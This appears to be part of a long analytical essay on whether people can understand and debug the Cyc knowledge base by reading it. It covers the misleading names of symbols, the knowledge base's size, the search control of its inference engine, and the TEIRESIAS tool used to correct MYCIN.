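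They rank approaches from level 0, with no world model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, which may be partly machine-made. They think writing the model by hand would probably give the best understanding of its assumptions, and point to aircraft controllers as a case where engineers have done this.

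However, they doubt that people can hand-write accurate enough models for systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, though they suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. This matters for the comparison with Cyc because much of common sense is about how people behave.

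They also calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 percent chance of error per step, this bound falls to about 37 percent over 100 steps. An audit that misses only rare errors can therefore still leave a weak guarantee. Lenat and Marcus similarly concede that a long chain of steps in Cyc can end in a false conclusion even when each step is usually true.

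### A new public knowledge resource

More than 50 researchers met at a workshop in 2025 to discuss what should succeed projects like Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting plan. It defines a knowledge resource as curated knowledge that people can examine and verify, whether it is written in logic, as a causal model or even in unambiguous English. Its authors include Witbrock and Forbus, who both worked with Cyc's knowledge for years.

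Their plan would keep Cyc's emphasis on context and recorded sources, but pair each formal statement with the text, image or video that supports it. Doing so is better than recording only an engineer's name, at least for documented knowledge. They want a nonprofit foundation to run the resource as open source under a permissive licence, so that outsiders could check it. Engineers would install parts of it as easily as they install a software library.

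Chaudhri and colleagues would have language models draft much of the formal knowledge and people review the drafts. They also want tests that examine the reasoning steps and knowledge behind an answer, as well as the answer itself, and they suggest using Cyc to generate these tests. By checking justifications, such tests would catch a system that reached the right answer from a false assertion.

They acknowledge that large knowledge resources become difficult for casual users to understand, and suggest that language models could act as go-betweens. But a user who relies on a language model to explain the assertions does not inspect them directly, and would need another way to check that the explanation is accurate.

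## The view that names and size defeat the reader

Critics have two separate reasons for doubting that people can understand a knowledge base by reading it. The first is that an assertion seems clear because its symbols look like English words, but the system would draw the same conclusions if the symbols were gibberish. The second is that nobody can keep millions of sentences in mind, even if every symbol means exactly what its name suggests. A knowledge base can have either problem without the other. The nine-line zoo example is short enough for anyone to read, but its names could still mislead.

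### Names that promise too much

Drew McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) humorously describes the bad habits of AI researchers, which he admitted to sharing. One is the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer hopes part of a program will do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop `UNDERSTAND` might persuade himself and others that it understands something. McDermott advised such researchers to call the loop `G0034` and see whether they could still convince anyone. They could also name it after what the code does. If it finds intersections in networks of nodes, a reader can check the name `NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER` against the code.

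Two of the names McDermott criticised also appear in descriptions of Cyc. Ireson-Paine, in a review also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott devoted three pages to the misuse of "is a". His criticism mostly doesn't apply to Cyc's `isa`, because its designers gave it only one job, stating class membership. If they had called it `R1`, the engine would treat it the same way, and a reader could work out its job from the conclusions it leads to.

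The other name is "context", which McDermott regretted that Conniver, an AI programming language he had helped design, used for multiple databases, because it made understanding a sentence in context sound easy. Cyc's microtheories control which assertions the engine may use together. Someone who knows only the word "context" might also expect the system to work out which context a speaker has in mind, which is a different and much harder problem.

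Cyc's planners knew that a term's name gives the machine no information about what the term means, and they illustrated this in 1985 with a coded medical rule. They thought they could solve the problem by connecting each term to many others.

### Replacing every label with a random string

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that such connections still leave the reader guessing. He starts from a small diagram of cause and effect in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, the season affects how much it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

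The diagram looks easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't depend on its words. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects a person's bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect their sleep, and how their sleep affects the next day's work. When Wentworth replaces the words with random strings, the diagram has the same content but no longer looks easy to understand. He calls the original labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language used in much early AI.

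He takes interpreting a system to mean connecting the things inside it to things in the world. Researchers studying a neural network might find a neuron that responds reliably to trees and conclude that it detects trees. To do the same for a logical system, they would have to remove the labels and work out from the rest which symbol stood for trees. He thinks people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. He even suggests it is lucky that neural networks are winning, because an unlabelled neuron doesn't tempt anyone to think they already understand it.

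The same replacement works on three lines of the zoo example, if "animals that lay eggs" simply means whatever lays eggs:

| Assertion | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Platypuses lay eggs. | Every G14 has G09. |
| 5 | Animals that lay eggs have feathers. | Everything with G09 has G77. |
| 7 | Pat is a platypus. | G52 is a G14. |

All three are available in the zoo context. The engine derives "G52 has G09" from 7 and 3, then "G52 has G77" from that and 5. A reader can follow these steps as easily as with the labels, but cannot tell that anything has gone wrong. Anyone who has seen a platypus would be surprised if the conclusion read "Pat has feathers".

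The unlabelled lines fit other subjects just as well. G14 could stand for smartphones, G09 for a battery, G77 for some risk of fire, and G52 for a particular phone. Adding assertions rules out many of these alternatives, which is what Cyc's planners were counting on. But if someone changes "platypus" to "echidna" in all nine lines, the general statements are as true or false as before, because echidnas are also mammals that lay eggs. An engineer could add that platypuses have webbed feet, but that rules out echidnas only if the symbol for webbed feet stands for webbed feet.

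If Cyc's staff renamed every constant at random, the derivations would be the same, and Wentworth's argument depends only on that. Users would still notice the change because the English answers would turn into nonsense.

### Smith's objection to Cyc

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, had already objected to Cyc on related grounds. *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) is his reply to a long defence of the project by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems. Smith thought they had gone straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to the details of a program without asking what makes a symbol mean something. In his view, a symbol's meaning depends on how people or machines use it and on their situation. Written sentences do not capture all of that, and an encyclopedia makes sense to its readers because they already live in the world it describes.

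Smith's argument goes further than the one about labels. Wentworth allows that a symbol may well stand for trees, but says that its label cannot establish this. If Smith is right, a symbol may have no fixed meaning. The coke article is a mild example, because the meaning of "hard" there depends on whether the reader is thinking of coal or diamonds.

Cyc's microtheories partly answer Smith's objection, since they let engineers record the circumstances in which a sentence holds. They don't answer his point about use, because the engineers describe those circumstances with more symbols. An inspector, though, needs her reading of a symbol to match the way the engine uses it, and that may not require Cyc to understand anything. People can discover that a pocket calculator adds wrongly even though it doesn't understand numbers.

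### What the replies establish

Readers of Wentworth's post raised several objections. One commenter, Ash Gray, separated two questions that the post treats as one. The first is how a system's parts combine to produce an output, and Gray thought logical models were much easier to understand than neural networks in this respect. The second is whether the labels correspond to the real things people would use them to describe, and Gray thought the two kinds of system were more alike here.

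The zoo table supports this distinction, since a reader can follow the derivation without any labels. Another commenter pointed out that someone reviewing a program can recognise a standard calculation and replace it with a library function without knowing what the quantities represent. So even if Wentworth is entirely right about labels, a reader of Cyc can still follow its derivations, which is very difficult to do with a neural network.

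Another commenter suggested that engineers settle the meaning of symbols when they build the system. Wentworth answered that variables in large programs also stop matching what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. But he agreed that the problem is much worse in a machine-generated system than in a hand-written one of the same size. The commenter thought this gave up the claim in the post's title. Wentworth replied that the comparison has to be between systems that can solve the same problems, and that people could not write such a system entirely by hand.

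That reply may be enough to defend his claim about machine-generated models, but Cyc's staff wrote most of Cyc by hand. By his own account, its labels should be more reliable than those in a machine-generated system of the same size.

The relabelling argument also has a gap. It shows that labels do not affect the system's behaviour, but they can still be good evidence of what the symbols represent. The labels in a fuse box do not affect the wiring, but they are informative because the electrician who wrote "kitchen" next to a switch usually knew which wires ran to the kitchen. Similarly, an engineer who names a symbol `Platypus` and then writes assertions about it has platypuses in mind both times. How good the evidence is depends on who wrote the label and what has happened since. Fuse box labels go out of date when someone rewires the house, and in Cyc dozens of people have written assertions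 using each other's symbols over four decades.

You can test a label in a fuse box by turning off the switch and seeing which lights go out. The nearest equivalent in Cyc is to ask questions whose answers depend on a symbol and check whether the answers fit its name. This requires querying the system as well as reading it.

Another objection was that a system with more structure leaves less to inspect. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic reasoning over a huge web of variables, they would regard this as great progress, even if they could not yet interpret the variables. People who build such a web themselves already know the method. Wentworth called this a decent argument and said he at least partially accepted it.

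Cyc has this advantage too, because its programmers wrote the inference engine and can read it. But the advantage is smaller than with a simple engine, because an inspector who wants to know everything Cyc might do with a symbol may have to understand some of its 1,100 or more heuristic modules.

Alex Khripin and Wentworth disagreed about whether a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels is interpretable. Khripin, who commented from experience with engineering systems, called it interpretable because anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because it doesn't reliably detect trees, so people who interpret it as a tree detector will get into trouble. They agree about what the program does and what a reader could learn from it, so they disagree mostly about what "interpretable" means.

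The example suggests that someone inspecting Cyc should read the assertions that use a symbol before trusting its name. This works well for a concept with a detailed definition, but less well for a basic one like "lays eggs" in the zoo example, where the nine lines contain no description of what laying an egg involves.

### What the argument about names predicts

If names mislead readers, some of the four tasks should suffer more than others.

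Readers' predictions should go wrong where they rely on the everyday meaning of a word, because the engine has only the assertions. The English comment on `SocialGathering` could lead readers to make this kind of mistake.

Names should matter less for tracing, because a justification lists the same assertions whatever the symbols are called. The reader still needs the names to decide which assertion is false, and may miss a false one because the names in it suggest something true.

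The effect should be worst when searching for unknown errors, because no bad answer has made the reader suspicious. The Cyc team's first reaction to GPT-3's faulty CycL is a little evidence for this, since they were specialists looking at a single sentence.

An engineer who corrects a rule to fit her own understanding of a symbol may break rules written by colleagues who understood it differently, even though both the old and new versions of the rule would look sensible.

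### When there is too much to read

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton questions the common claim that simple kinds of model are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton starts with the strictest meaning of transparency, simulatability, which requires that a person can take the model and an input and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.

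People may disagree about how long is reasonable, but because human abilities are limited, he thinks their answers could differ by only a few orders of magnitude. A large enough model of any kind will exceed any such limit. He therefore concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that "unwieldy rule lists" could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

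Lipton was writing about models that learn to predict a label from examples, and he did not discuss Cyc. He also compared a large rule list with a small network, whereas the networks people now contrast with Cyc are enormous. His argument shows that Cyc's form does not guarantee that people can understand it, but it doesn't show that Cyc is as hard to understand as a large language model.

He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a series of questions. In a balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with a million possible endings, reaching any one of them takes only about twenty questions, so a person could check a single path through a tree too large to memorise.

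One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post accepted that people could trace any single decision through a huge tree, but thought it would be very hard to predict what the tree would do in a new situation without running it. A researcher replied that being able to trace the decision was already a victory over neural networks. Both points can be true. Cyc's justifications resemble the path through the tree, and may be short even though the knowledge base is vast, but a tree has only one path for each case, while Cyc may find several arguments for and against the same conclusion.

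Cyc seems to satisfy a weaker kind of transparency that Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each part of the model to have an intuitive explanation. But he warns that an intuitive part can still mislead. In a statistical model of flu, the weight on vaccination may make it appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age. Cyc's default assertions have a similar weakness. "Mammals do not lay eggs" is easy to understand, but its effect on an answer about Pat depends on an exception elsewhere.

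### Byrnes's comparison of two sizes

Steven Byrnes, who the year before had proposed using Cyc to interpret neural networks, agreed with the main point of Wentworth's post but thought its title was too strong. He supposed that a neural network needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs a smaller number, M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some technical sense, but people can understand neither.

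The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, but people could work through the smaller number in only one of them. Showing only that Cyc has far fewer assertions than a language model has weights is therefore not very informative. Byrnes suggested a more modest title, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

Cyc doesn't fit either of his cases exactly. It has tens of millions of assertions, and people have labelled their parts, while his argument is about unlabelled parameters. Working out how long the assertions would take to read is one way to see whether there are too many.

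### Reading all of Cyc

Reading Liu's total of about 30 million assertions at ten seconds each would take 300 million seconds, or about 83,000 hours. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years.

Ten seconds is about right for simple facts, since Cycorp's volunteers reviewed a suggestion every six seconds. It is much too short for rules, which took reviewers about three minutes each. If every assertion took three minutes, reading them all would take 750 working years.

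Cyc is too large for one person to read, but a hundred people spending ten seconds on each assertion would finish in about five months. That is 42 person-years of work, about 2 percent of the 2,000 that went into building Cyc. So size does not prevent Cycorp from having someone look at every assertion once, although each reader would know only the hundredth they had read.

Checking combinations of assertions is a much bigger problem. A knowledge base with *n* assertions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The nine lines of the zoo example form 36 pairs, and a reader who compares assertions 3 and 5 can see that together they imply that platypuses have feathers. Thirty million assertions form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. At ten seconds a pair, checking them would take more than 600 million working years. Some errors arise only from three assertions together, and there are about 4.5 × 10²¹ sets of three.

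These figures overstate the work, because most pairs of assertions are unrelated. An assertion about croissants is unlikely to affect one about the papal bull, and the boundaries between contexts keep many other pairs from interacting. A program could discard such pairs. But if, purely for illustration, each assertion could interact with only a thousand others, 15 billion pairs would still remain. Checking them would take about 21,000 working years, ten times as long as people spent building Cyc.

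Reading a well-chosen part of Cyc can still be useful. For example, the philosopher Jack Copeland criticised Cyc's classification of the world after studying its upper levels. But Cyc has so many assertions that people are very unlikely to be able to check how they interact by reading alone.

### Large systems that people built and still use

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, gwern suggested that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on programs that reason with probabilities, disagreed and listed three human-written counterexamples: the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's program for calculating how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. Tan considered all three far more interpretable than learned neural models, even if they are too complex for any one person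 to understand.

This seems right, and it is an important limit on Lipton's argument. The strict test requires one person to work through the entire model, but nobody needs to work through an entire game engine to repair it. A programmer fixing the shadows can mostly ignore the code for collisions, because the people who wrote the two parts agreed on how the parts would exchange information. The relevant measure is how much someone has to understand to make a particular repair.

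Cyc is a less favourable case than a game engine because its designers wanted knowledge from one subject to help with another, so they could not seal its contexts off from each other as strictly as a programmer might. Its errors can also be harder to notice. If a character in a game falls through the floor, the next player sees it, but a false conclusion about platypuses may go unnoticed until someone asks about the animal.

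People can also use a system for years without finding all its errors. Tan's examples are good evidence that teams can maintain big systems, but not that anyone can find the remaining errors by reading the code.

Byrnes agreed that gwern had exaggerated, but he doubted that readable structure would survive in a model of the whole world, which would have to include everything from the usual colour of tyres to when it is in poor taste to wear white. He was mainly worried about models that machines would build, and Tan acknowledged that automatic methods for writing programs were still in their infancy. Cyc's staff wrote down much the same kind of miscellaneous knowledge by hand. Its structure therefore has a better chance of being readable than that of a machine-built model, but Cyc covers only what people had time to enter.

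### What the argument about size predicts

A large knowledge base should be hard to predict even for a reader who understands every symbol, because she cannot know whether an assertion she hasn't read would change the conclusion. She should do better on a narrow question in a small context with few links to other contexts.

Tracing a wrong answer should stay manageable as the knowledge base grows, if the justification is short. A missing answer is harder to trace, because the reader may have to search a large part of the knowledge base for whatever is absent or blocked.

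As the knowledge base grows, searching for unknown errors should get harder faster than any other task. Doubling the number of assertions doubles the time needed to read them, but it increases the number of pairs of assertions about fourfold. An engineer can correct an assertion in seconds but may still be unable to read everything that depends on it.

An experiment could separate the two arguments. Researchers would give people a small knowledge base with a few hidden errors, vary whether the names were accurate, random or subtly misleading, and then add more assertions. If size is the main problem, readers with accurate names should do well at first and miss more errors as the knowledge base grows. If names are the main problem, readers with misleading names should miss errors even in nine lines.

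## Whether reading the assertions tells you what the system will conclude

A reader who understands every symbol and has read every assertion relevant to her question avoids both problems that critics describe, but she may still predict the wrong answer, because the assertions determine only what follows from them logically. Cyc's answer also depends on which assertions the engine can use for that question, which steps it tries first, how it ranks conflicting arguments, and when it stops.

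### From the written sentence to the stored form

Cyc keeps each assertion in two forms. Engineers write at what Cycorp calls the epistemological level, and the engine works mostly at the heuristic level. Cycorp compares converting between the levels to compiling and decompiling code. If the conversion program works correctly, the engine uses the same assertion that the reader sees, in a different form.

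But this doesn't guarantee that the engine will find everything that follows from the assertions. The component best suited to that was a general theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of logic to sentences on any subject. Siegel and colleagues still listed one as part of the engine in 2004. In a footnote to his paper with Marcus, Lenat wrote that the engine had turned to the prover as a last resort on more than a million queries in a row, and the prover had run out of time on all of them. Cycorp "quietly" turned it off around 2013. According to Lenat and Marcus, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

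Turning off the prover probably lost Cyc few answers, if any, since the prover was not finding them. But a reader who correctly works out that a conclusion follows from the assertions still can't be sure the engine will reach it. That depends on whether the programmers have given it a fast enough method for that kind of question, which the reader can't tell from the assertions alone.

### Working backwards from a question about Pat

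Suppose someone asks, in the zoo context, whether the keepers feed Pat grain. The engine looks for a rule whose "then" part matches the question, and replaces the question with the rule's "if" part. Cycorp calls this step transformation. When the engine can settle part of a question directly, it uses what Cycorp's *Removal modules* calls a removal module, so named because that part no longer needs an answer.

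1. Do the keepers feed Pat grain? Assertion 6 states that keepers feed grain to animals with feathers. It belongs to the poultry-farm context, but assertion 9 lets the zoo context use it. The engine now asks whether Pat has feathers.
2. Assertion 5, also from the farm, states that animals that lay eggs have feathers. The engine now asks whether Pat lays eggs.
3. Two assertions in the base context could help. "Hens lay eggs" leads to the question of whether Pat is a hen, which nothing supports. "Platypuses lay eggs" leads to the question of whether Pat is a platypus.
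4. Assertion 7 states that Pat is a platypus, so the search succeeds.

The engine concludes that Pat lays eggs, that Pat has feathers and that the keepers feed Pat grain. Only the first is true of a real platypus, which has fur and eats small water animals.

Yet each assertion looks true in its own context. On a poultry farm, the animals that lay eggs have feathers, and the keepers feed them grain. Even assertion 9 looks useful, because it lets the engine conclude correctly that Henny, the zoo's hen, gets grain. The engine reaches the false conclusion only when it combines the farm's rules with the facts about platypuses.

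A careful reader could predict the conclusion by following the same four steps, but she would have to ignore what she knows about platypuses and notice that a rule under the heading "poultry farm" also applies outside it. This is manageable with nine lines, since the engine has a choice of rules only at step 3.

### Choosing what to try next

Cyc's engine has far more choices. Cycorp's *Inference harness* lists three main parts of the program that searches for answers: the Strategist, the Tactician and the Worker. The Strategist selects a Tactician based on limits on time and other resources (Cycorp, 2021). The Tactician stores possible steps and selects which ones the Worker carries out. Cycorp calls each step, which is one unit of inference, a "tactic". According to its public glossary, Cycorp reserves further details for employees.

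According to Cycorp, heuristic modules signal when they could help with a question. The engine chooses one or two to work on it for a while, and they may pass smaller questions back to the whole group. Lenat and Marcus write that the engine chooses the most efficient module that can make progress. Each module has a time estimate. The engine doesn't start modules whose estimates are too long, and it interrupts any that exceed their estimates. A reader would therefore need these estimates as well as the assertions to predict the engine's next step.

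Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016), in *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases*, explain the choice in more detail. Each unfinished question in the search gets scores from several functions. The engine multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and works next on the question with the highest total:

*f(s)* = Σ *wᵢ fᵢ(s)*

Here *s* is the unfinished question, *fᵢ(s)* is the score from one function, and *wᵢ* is that function's weight.

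Without good scores, the engine wastes time on rules that fit the form of a question but not its subject. When asked what smaller events make up a birthday party, it may try a rule about molecules absorbing light, because that rule also concludes that one kind of event is part of another. The restrictions on vocabulary don't prevent this, because they require a type of situation and a birthday party is one.

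Sharma and colleagues used machine learning to improve the scores in two ways. First, a program collected cases in which a rule had succeeded and identified the kinds of things its variables had stood for. One rule about locations, for example, had succeeded with the University of Minnesota, Minneapolis and the state of Minnesota. From 1,900 such cases, the program learned that the larger place should be a geographical region. When someone asks what is inside a particular leaf cell, the engine therefore leaves that rule until late in the search. The experiments used 18,383 of these filters, called decision trees.

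The second method was a statistical model, trained on 2.5 million data points from earlier searches, that estimated how many answers an unfinished question would produce. The researchers had first tried to predict whether the engine would succeed, but the results were not encouraging. The better model used properties such as the number of conditions in the question and the number of steps already taken. It also needed information from random probes, in which the program follows one path a short way to see how quickly the search branches. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the information available at a question is not enough to predict how complex the search that follows from it will be.

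This is significant evidence about prediction, even though nobody in the study was trying to predict answers by reading. Researchers with access to the engine and millions of examples, which someone reading only the text lacks, still found it useful to run part of the search before estimating how the rest would go.

Cycorp's researchers have used learning more than once to guide Cyc's search, so people may not have written everything that determines its answers. *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007) describes a module trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to how well its choices turn out. The trained module outperformed the one in ResearchCyc, the version for researchers, even though people had "hand-tuned" that module "with considerable effort". *Cyc Architecture and API* also describes the Experience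 Based Tactician, a part of the engine that learns which steps to favour. People can still read the assertions, but the weights that decide which ones the engine tries first may come from training.

### When a derivable answer becomes no answer

The search order affects the answer because the engine stops after a set time. Sharma and colleagues tested 3,748 queries with a limit of five minutes each, first with only the engine's other scoring functions, then with both learned methods added.

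| Subject of the queries | Number | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% |

Overall, the proportion of queries answered rose from about 45 to 94 percent, a gain of roughly 1,850. The experiment changed the order of the search but not the knowledge. So for nearly half the queries, someone who correctly worked out that an answer followed from the assertions, and expected the system to find it, would have been right only about the second run.

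The researchers chose difficult queries and left out those that Cyc could answer in a few milliseconds without chaining rules, so the effect on a typical mix of questions would be smaller. The percentages also count answers found, whether or not they were correct.

Cycorp's tests take these limits into account. Siegel and colleagues report that a test could record how many answers the engine found within 30 seconds, how long it took to find the expected ones, and why it stopped. Staff could run the same question with different settings, storing each combination as a separate version of the test. According to *Cyc Architecture and API*, users can change dozens of settings and resume an unfinished search by giving the engine more time.

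When the engine finds nothing, the conclusion may be false, but it's also possible that the knowledge is missing or that the engine stopped too soon.

A time limit can also hide a false conclusion. Suppose the zoo system runs out of time after two transformations. It can still conclude that Pat lays eggs, which takes one, and that Pat has feathers, which takes two. It can't conclude that the keepers feed Pat grain, which takes three. If a programmer later makes the engine faster, the system will reach that false conclusion, although nobody has changed an assertion. Until then, someone who had predicted it from reading the assertions would have seemed mistaken.

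### Comparing the arguments

Even to reach the correct conclusion that Pat the platypus lays eggs, the engine has to resolve a conflict between two arguments. One is that platypuses are mammals, and mammals by default do not lay eggs. The other is that platypuses lay eggs. The engine uses the second because a rule about platypuses is more specific than one about mammals. A reader who found only the first would wrongly predict that Pat does not lay eggs.

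Lenat and Marcus's example of Fred in Vitoria includes a third argument besides the ones based on his nationality and his city. Comparatively few people in the world speak Basque, which is a weak reason to think he doesn't speak it at home. Cyc also ranks the argument based on his city above this one.

Cycorp's *Technology Overview* adds that the engine discards arguments that contradict themselves before comparing the rest. If strong arguments remain on both sides and neither takes priority, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation. So a reader who finds a good argument for a default conclusion can't safely predict that Cyc will accept it.

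The engine can only compare arguments it has found. If it runs out of time before reaching an exception, it could in principle return the general rule's answer, which would be worse than returning nothing. Lenat and Marcus do not discuss this case, so it is unclear how often it happens or whether Cyc has a safeguard against it.

### Which assertions a question can reach

The context of a question determines which assertions are visible, meaning the engine can use them in a proof. If someone asks about Pat in the poultry-farm context, the engine can use the rules about eggs and feathers but not the fact that Pat is a platypus, so it concludes nothing about Pat. In the zoo context without assertion 9, it concludes that Pat lays eggs but not that Pat has feathers. Assertion 9 doesn't mention platypuses, eggs or feathers, so someone searching for those words would not find it.

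According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, plus functions that combine them to create more. The context for Canadian professional hockey is a specialisation of five others: Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900, and the real world. A reader who wants to know every assertion visible there has to look through all five and the contexts they inherit from.

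Cycorp also uses contexts to keep clients' private knowledge separate. Two applications with access to different contexts may therefore use very different proofs for the same question. A reader needs to know which application will receive the question before trying to predict the answer from the knowledge base.

Some of Cyc's rules are about the contexts themselves. If a fact holds in one context and a rule that would use it holds in a second, Cyc needs further rules to decide which other contexts the conclusion should hold in. The *Technology Overview* explains that as the engine moves into more distant contexts, it eventually reaches contradictions, which cause it to stop reasoning in that direction. This safeguard would not help with Pat, because none of the nine assertions conflicts with the conclusion that Pat has feathers.

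### A former employee's account

We have assumed so far that the engine derives its answers from the assertions. In a public online discussion in 2019, an anonymous person who claimed to have worked at Cycorp for a few years questioned how far this was true of its client projects. They wrote that common-sense knowledge played some part, but that much of the output came from algorithms staff had written by hand, either in the engine or in the ontology, Cyc's system of concepts.

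The former employee blamed this partly on deadlines. They wrote that Lenat expected Cyc to derive certain results from general principles, but that programmers sometimes built special methods at the last minute to make a demonstration work. Colleagues disagreed even about how the system worked in practice. The code contained whole systems that duplicated each other's functions, some written twenty years apart, and nothing indicated which still worked or which to use.

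This is unverified testimony from one person, but it is not simply hostile. The writer praised their colleagues and some technical advances in the engine, and thought that certain applications needed Cyc's inferential power. The writer also reported that Cycorp had given up on finding every answer and aimed to find one most of the time, which fits Lenat's later disclosure about the theorem prover.

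Cycorp confirms that people write special methods, but presents this as a sensible way to make Cyc faster. Lenat and Marcus explain that if an application gets the right answers too slowly, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to human experts and asks how they avoid so many steps. This often leads to a new heuristic module, sometimes with its own way of storing the knowledge. For example, a project on chemical reactions led to a module for balancing equations. In this account, the module is a shortcut to an answer Cyc could already derive, whereas the former employee described methods that produced answers Cyc was not deriving.

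A reader trying to predict what the system will conclude can ignore a module that only speeds up a derivation, as long as she knows it is correct. But if the module supplies something that the assertions do not imply, she has to read its code, and the text of the knowledge base will mislead her about where the answer came from.

The *Technology Overview* seems to contradict the former employee. It claims that typically more than 95 percent of the knowledge an application uses in an answer and its justification was acquired by Cyc years earlier. But the document is promotional and does not explain how Cycorp measured the figure. The figure also covers only knowledge, so an answer could use mostly old assertions and still depend on a new special algorithm. Cycorp could settle the question by switching off the modules written for a particular project and counting how many of the project's answers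 Cyc could still produce if given plenty of time.

### How well a reader could do

Reading the assertions is probably a good way to predict conclusions that take one or two steps in a small context, especially if the reader can see every exception. It also helps her identify conclusions the engine might reach, such as the one about Pat's feathers. She can't rely on it to predict that Cyc will not draw a conclusion, because she would need to know about every other visible assertion. It is also a poor way to predict whether Cyc will answer a difficult question within the time limit. The results from Sharma and colleagues are strong evidence for this last point. The other judgements rest mostly on how the engine works, because the experiments measured the system and not its readers.

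Cycorp could fairly easily measure how well people can predict Cyc's answers from reading its assertions. Knowledge engineers could read and search the assertions without running queries, then predict Cyc's answers to a few hundred questions, including whether it would answer within 30 seconds. Researchers would then run the questions and score each prediction against Cyc's actual answer, even if that answer was false.

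Cycorp already has many suitable questions. In 2004 it had 2,606 stored tests, each with the results that would count as success. Those results record what each test's author thought Cyc ought to answer, so they are not predictions of what it would answer.

The questions would need careful selection, because people can often guess a sensible answer without reading any assertions. In the same 2019 discussion, someone who identified themselves as a current employee said that one of Cycorp's common-sense tests is whether a person would dislike touching an incandescent bulb while the lamp is on. Cyc answers yes, with a justification of more than twenty lines, but almost anybody would predict that answer. Another participant raised the harder case of a bulb that has just been switched off and is still hot. The rule in the justification covers only bulbs that are on, so a reader would have to check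 whether another assertion deals with cooling before predicting Cyc's answer.

One group of participants should therefore see only the questions, to show how well they can predict Cyc's answers from common sense alone. A second group would also see the assertions and their contexts, and a third would see a description of the engine and its settings as well. The most informative questions would be those that Cyc gets wrong, like the one about Pat's grain, because a reader who relies on common sense will mispredict Cyc's answer. If the second group did no better than the first on these questions, reading the assertions would not have improved their predictions. Running the questions again with a five-minute limit would show how many predictions had failed only because the engine stopped too early.

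## Finding the cause of a wrong or missing answer

The inference engine has already run by the time someone traces a bad answer, so she doesn't have to predict what it will do. If the answer comes with a justification, she also has a short list of assertions to check. She still has to work out which one is wrong, and programmers have been building tools to help with this since the 1970s.

### TEIRESIAS and the missing rule

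Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS to help medical experts correct MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections. The experts usually couldn't program, so a programmer normally had to translate between them and MYCIN. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session in which an expert uses TEIRESIAS without a programmer's help.

MYCIN had listed two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, as probable causes of a patient's infection. The expert said *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that *Klebsiella* and a kind of *Proteus* were missing. TEIRESIAS then led him back through MYCIN's reasoning, starting with the wrong answer.

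1. It displayed Rule 184, which had produced the answer. According to this rule, if an organism has certain features under the microscope, tolerates both air and its absence, and belongs to no known family, there is weak evidence that it is *Pseudomonas*. The expert said that the rule was correct but should not have applied to this patient.
2. It asked which condition should have failed. The expert said that MYCIN should have known the family, Enterobacteriaceae.
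3. It displayed the two rules that could have identified this family, and marked the condition that had blocked each one. One of them, for example, applied only to infections that patients had caught in hospital. The expert said that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied.
4. It asked whether a rule was missing. The expert said yes, and TEIRESIAS requested a rule that would identify the family in this patient's case.

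The expert typed the new rule in English. TEIRESIAS at first turned his two conditions into four, and he had to correct them. The program then compared the new rule with existing ones and found that rules with conditions on the type of infection and the site of the culture usually also had one on where the organism had entered the body. He accepted its suggestion to add the condition that the organism had entered through the gut. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, *Pseudomonas* was gone and both missing bacteria had appeared, because another rule could now use the family to identify them.

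This is an impressive result for one new rule, but Davis had created the fault himself by deleting an existing rule, chosen to demonstrate many of the program's features. TEIRESIAS addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis", so the person answering its questions probably knew which rule was missing. The session shows that the questions can lead an expert to a missing rule, but it is weak evidence that a physician who didn't already know about it would have found it. Davis thought the method best suited to a nearly finished knowledge base, where a fault may come from one or a few missing rules.

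According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the infectious-disease specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, although the MYCIN team considered the experiment highly successful. The team also found that an expert sometimes needed to know how a new rule would affect the overall solution. It had wrongly assumed that experts could write rules without learning how MYCIN would use them.

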